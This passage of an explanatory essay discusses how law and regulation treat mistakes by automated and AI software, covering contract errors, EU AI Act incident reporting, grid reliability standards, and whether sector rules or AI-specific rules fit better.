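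The law on obvious mistakes is less settled. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld trades that one company's software had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether that company had exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. This approach suits software that follows fixed rules, because a person chose those rules. If a language model orders 1,600 cartons of milk instead of 16, no programmer chose or foresaw that number. A court might instead ask whether the supplier should have realised that a small shop didn't want 1,600 cartons. That would be easier to show if a person at the supplier had read the order.

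Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on a maximum order size in advance. If the shop's contract with its supplier makes orders above 100 cartons invalid until a named person confirms them, the two companies don't have to decide whose mistake an unconfirmed order was.

### What nobody has to report

Suppliers of high-risk AI in the EU will have to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A six-hour blackout is serious but arguably not irreversible, so the two-day deadline may not apply. Near misses don't count as incidents, so a supplier doesn't have to report a dangerous command from its software if an interlock blocks it, although knowing about the command would help anyone else running the same software.

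North American utilities report events based on their effect on the grid, such as the complete loss of monitoring or control at a control centre for 30 minutes. Such a threshold can leave many failures unreported, as the fall in reported failures after the 2019 rule change suggests. An AI tool that gave bad advice for an hour while everything else worked would not meet the threshold. Shops and offices generally have no duty to report software failures unless someone is hurt or the failure breaks another rule, such as one on food safety.

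Without these reports, nobody can work out how often the software fails. In the earlier example of an automatic scheme that protects a city's power supply, engineers needed about 85 uses without a failure to be confident in it. A utility whose scheme acts four times a year would need about 21 years to reach that number. Twenty utilities with the same scheme would need just over a year, but only if they shared every result, including the uneventful ones. Utilities have an incentive to withhold failures that could lead to penalties, so a confidential reporting system, like those aviation regulators use for near misses, would probably collect more reports.

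### Stricter rules or existing ones

The argument for relying on sector rules is that they regulate the outcome. The N−1 rule forbids a dangerous flow of power whether an engineer, an optimiser or a language model chose it, and the regulators who enforce it understand grids. A second set of rules adds paperwork and disputes over definitions, as the Commission's two anomaly detectors show. The EU has partly accepted this argument for products. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission can limit the AI Act's duties where product law already has similar ones, and that machinery is no longer directly under the Act. These changes do not cover grid software in the infrastructure category.

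Business groups also complained, fairly, about the timing. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the guidelines were due on 2 February 2026 and that more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause. The Commission published its drafts on 19 May, so companies would have had 75 days to read them and comply by the original deadline.

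The argument for stricter rules is that sector rules tend to follow disasters and cover only their own sector. NERC required a monitor for alarm software only after the 2003 blackout. The next gap in the rules may be outside the control room. If a manufacturer's faulty update switched on a million 3-kilowatt heat pumps at once, it would add 3,000 megawatts of demand. In the earlier example, a sudden shortfall a third that size would bring a grid to the point of cutting off customers within about six seconds. NERC's standards wouldn't apply to the manufacturer. The EU's high-risk duties would apply only if a government had designated the manufacturer as critical and the update system counted as a safety component.

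A rule based on how much power a company can switch would cover that case better than a rule based on AI, because a fixed timer could do the same damage. Regulators could require any company that can switch more than, say, 100 megawatts at once (about 33,000 homes at 3 kilowatts each) to stagger its commands, test its updates on a few homes first and report failures. Transmission grid owners need less new law because the standards already cover the results, but regulators should collect reports on AI tools before those tools are allowed to act alone. The case for special rules is weak for ordering software, because the company that chose the software bears most of the loss from a bad order.
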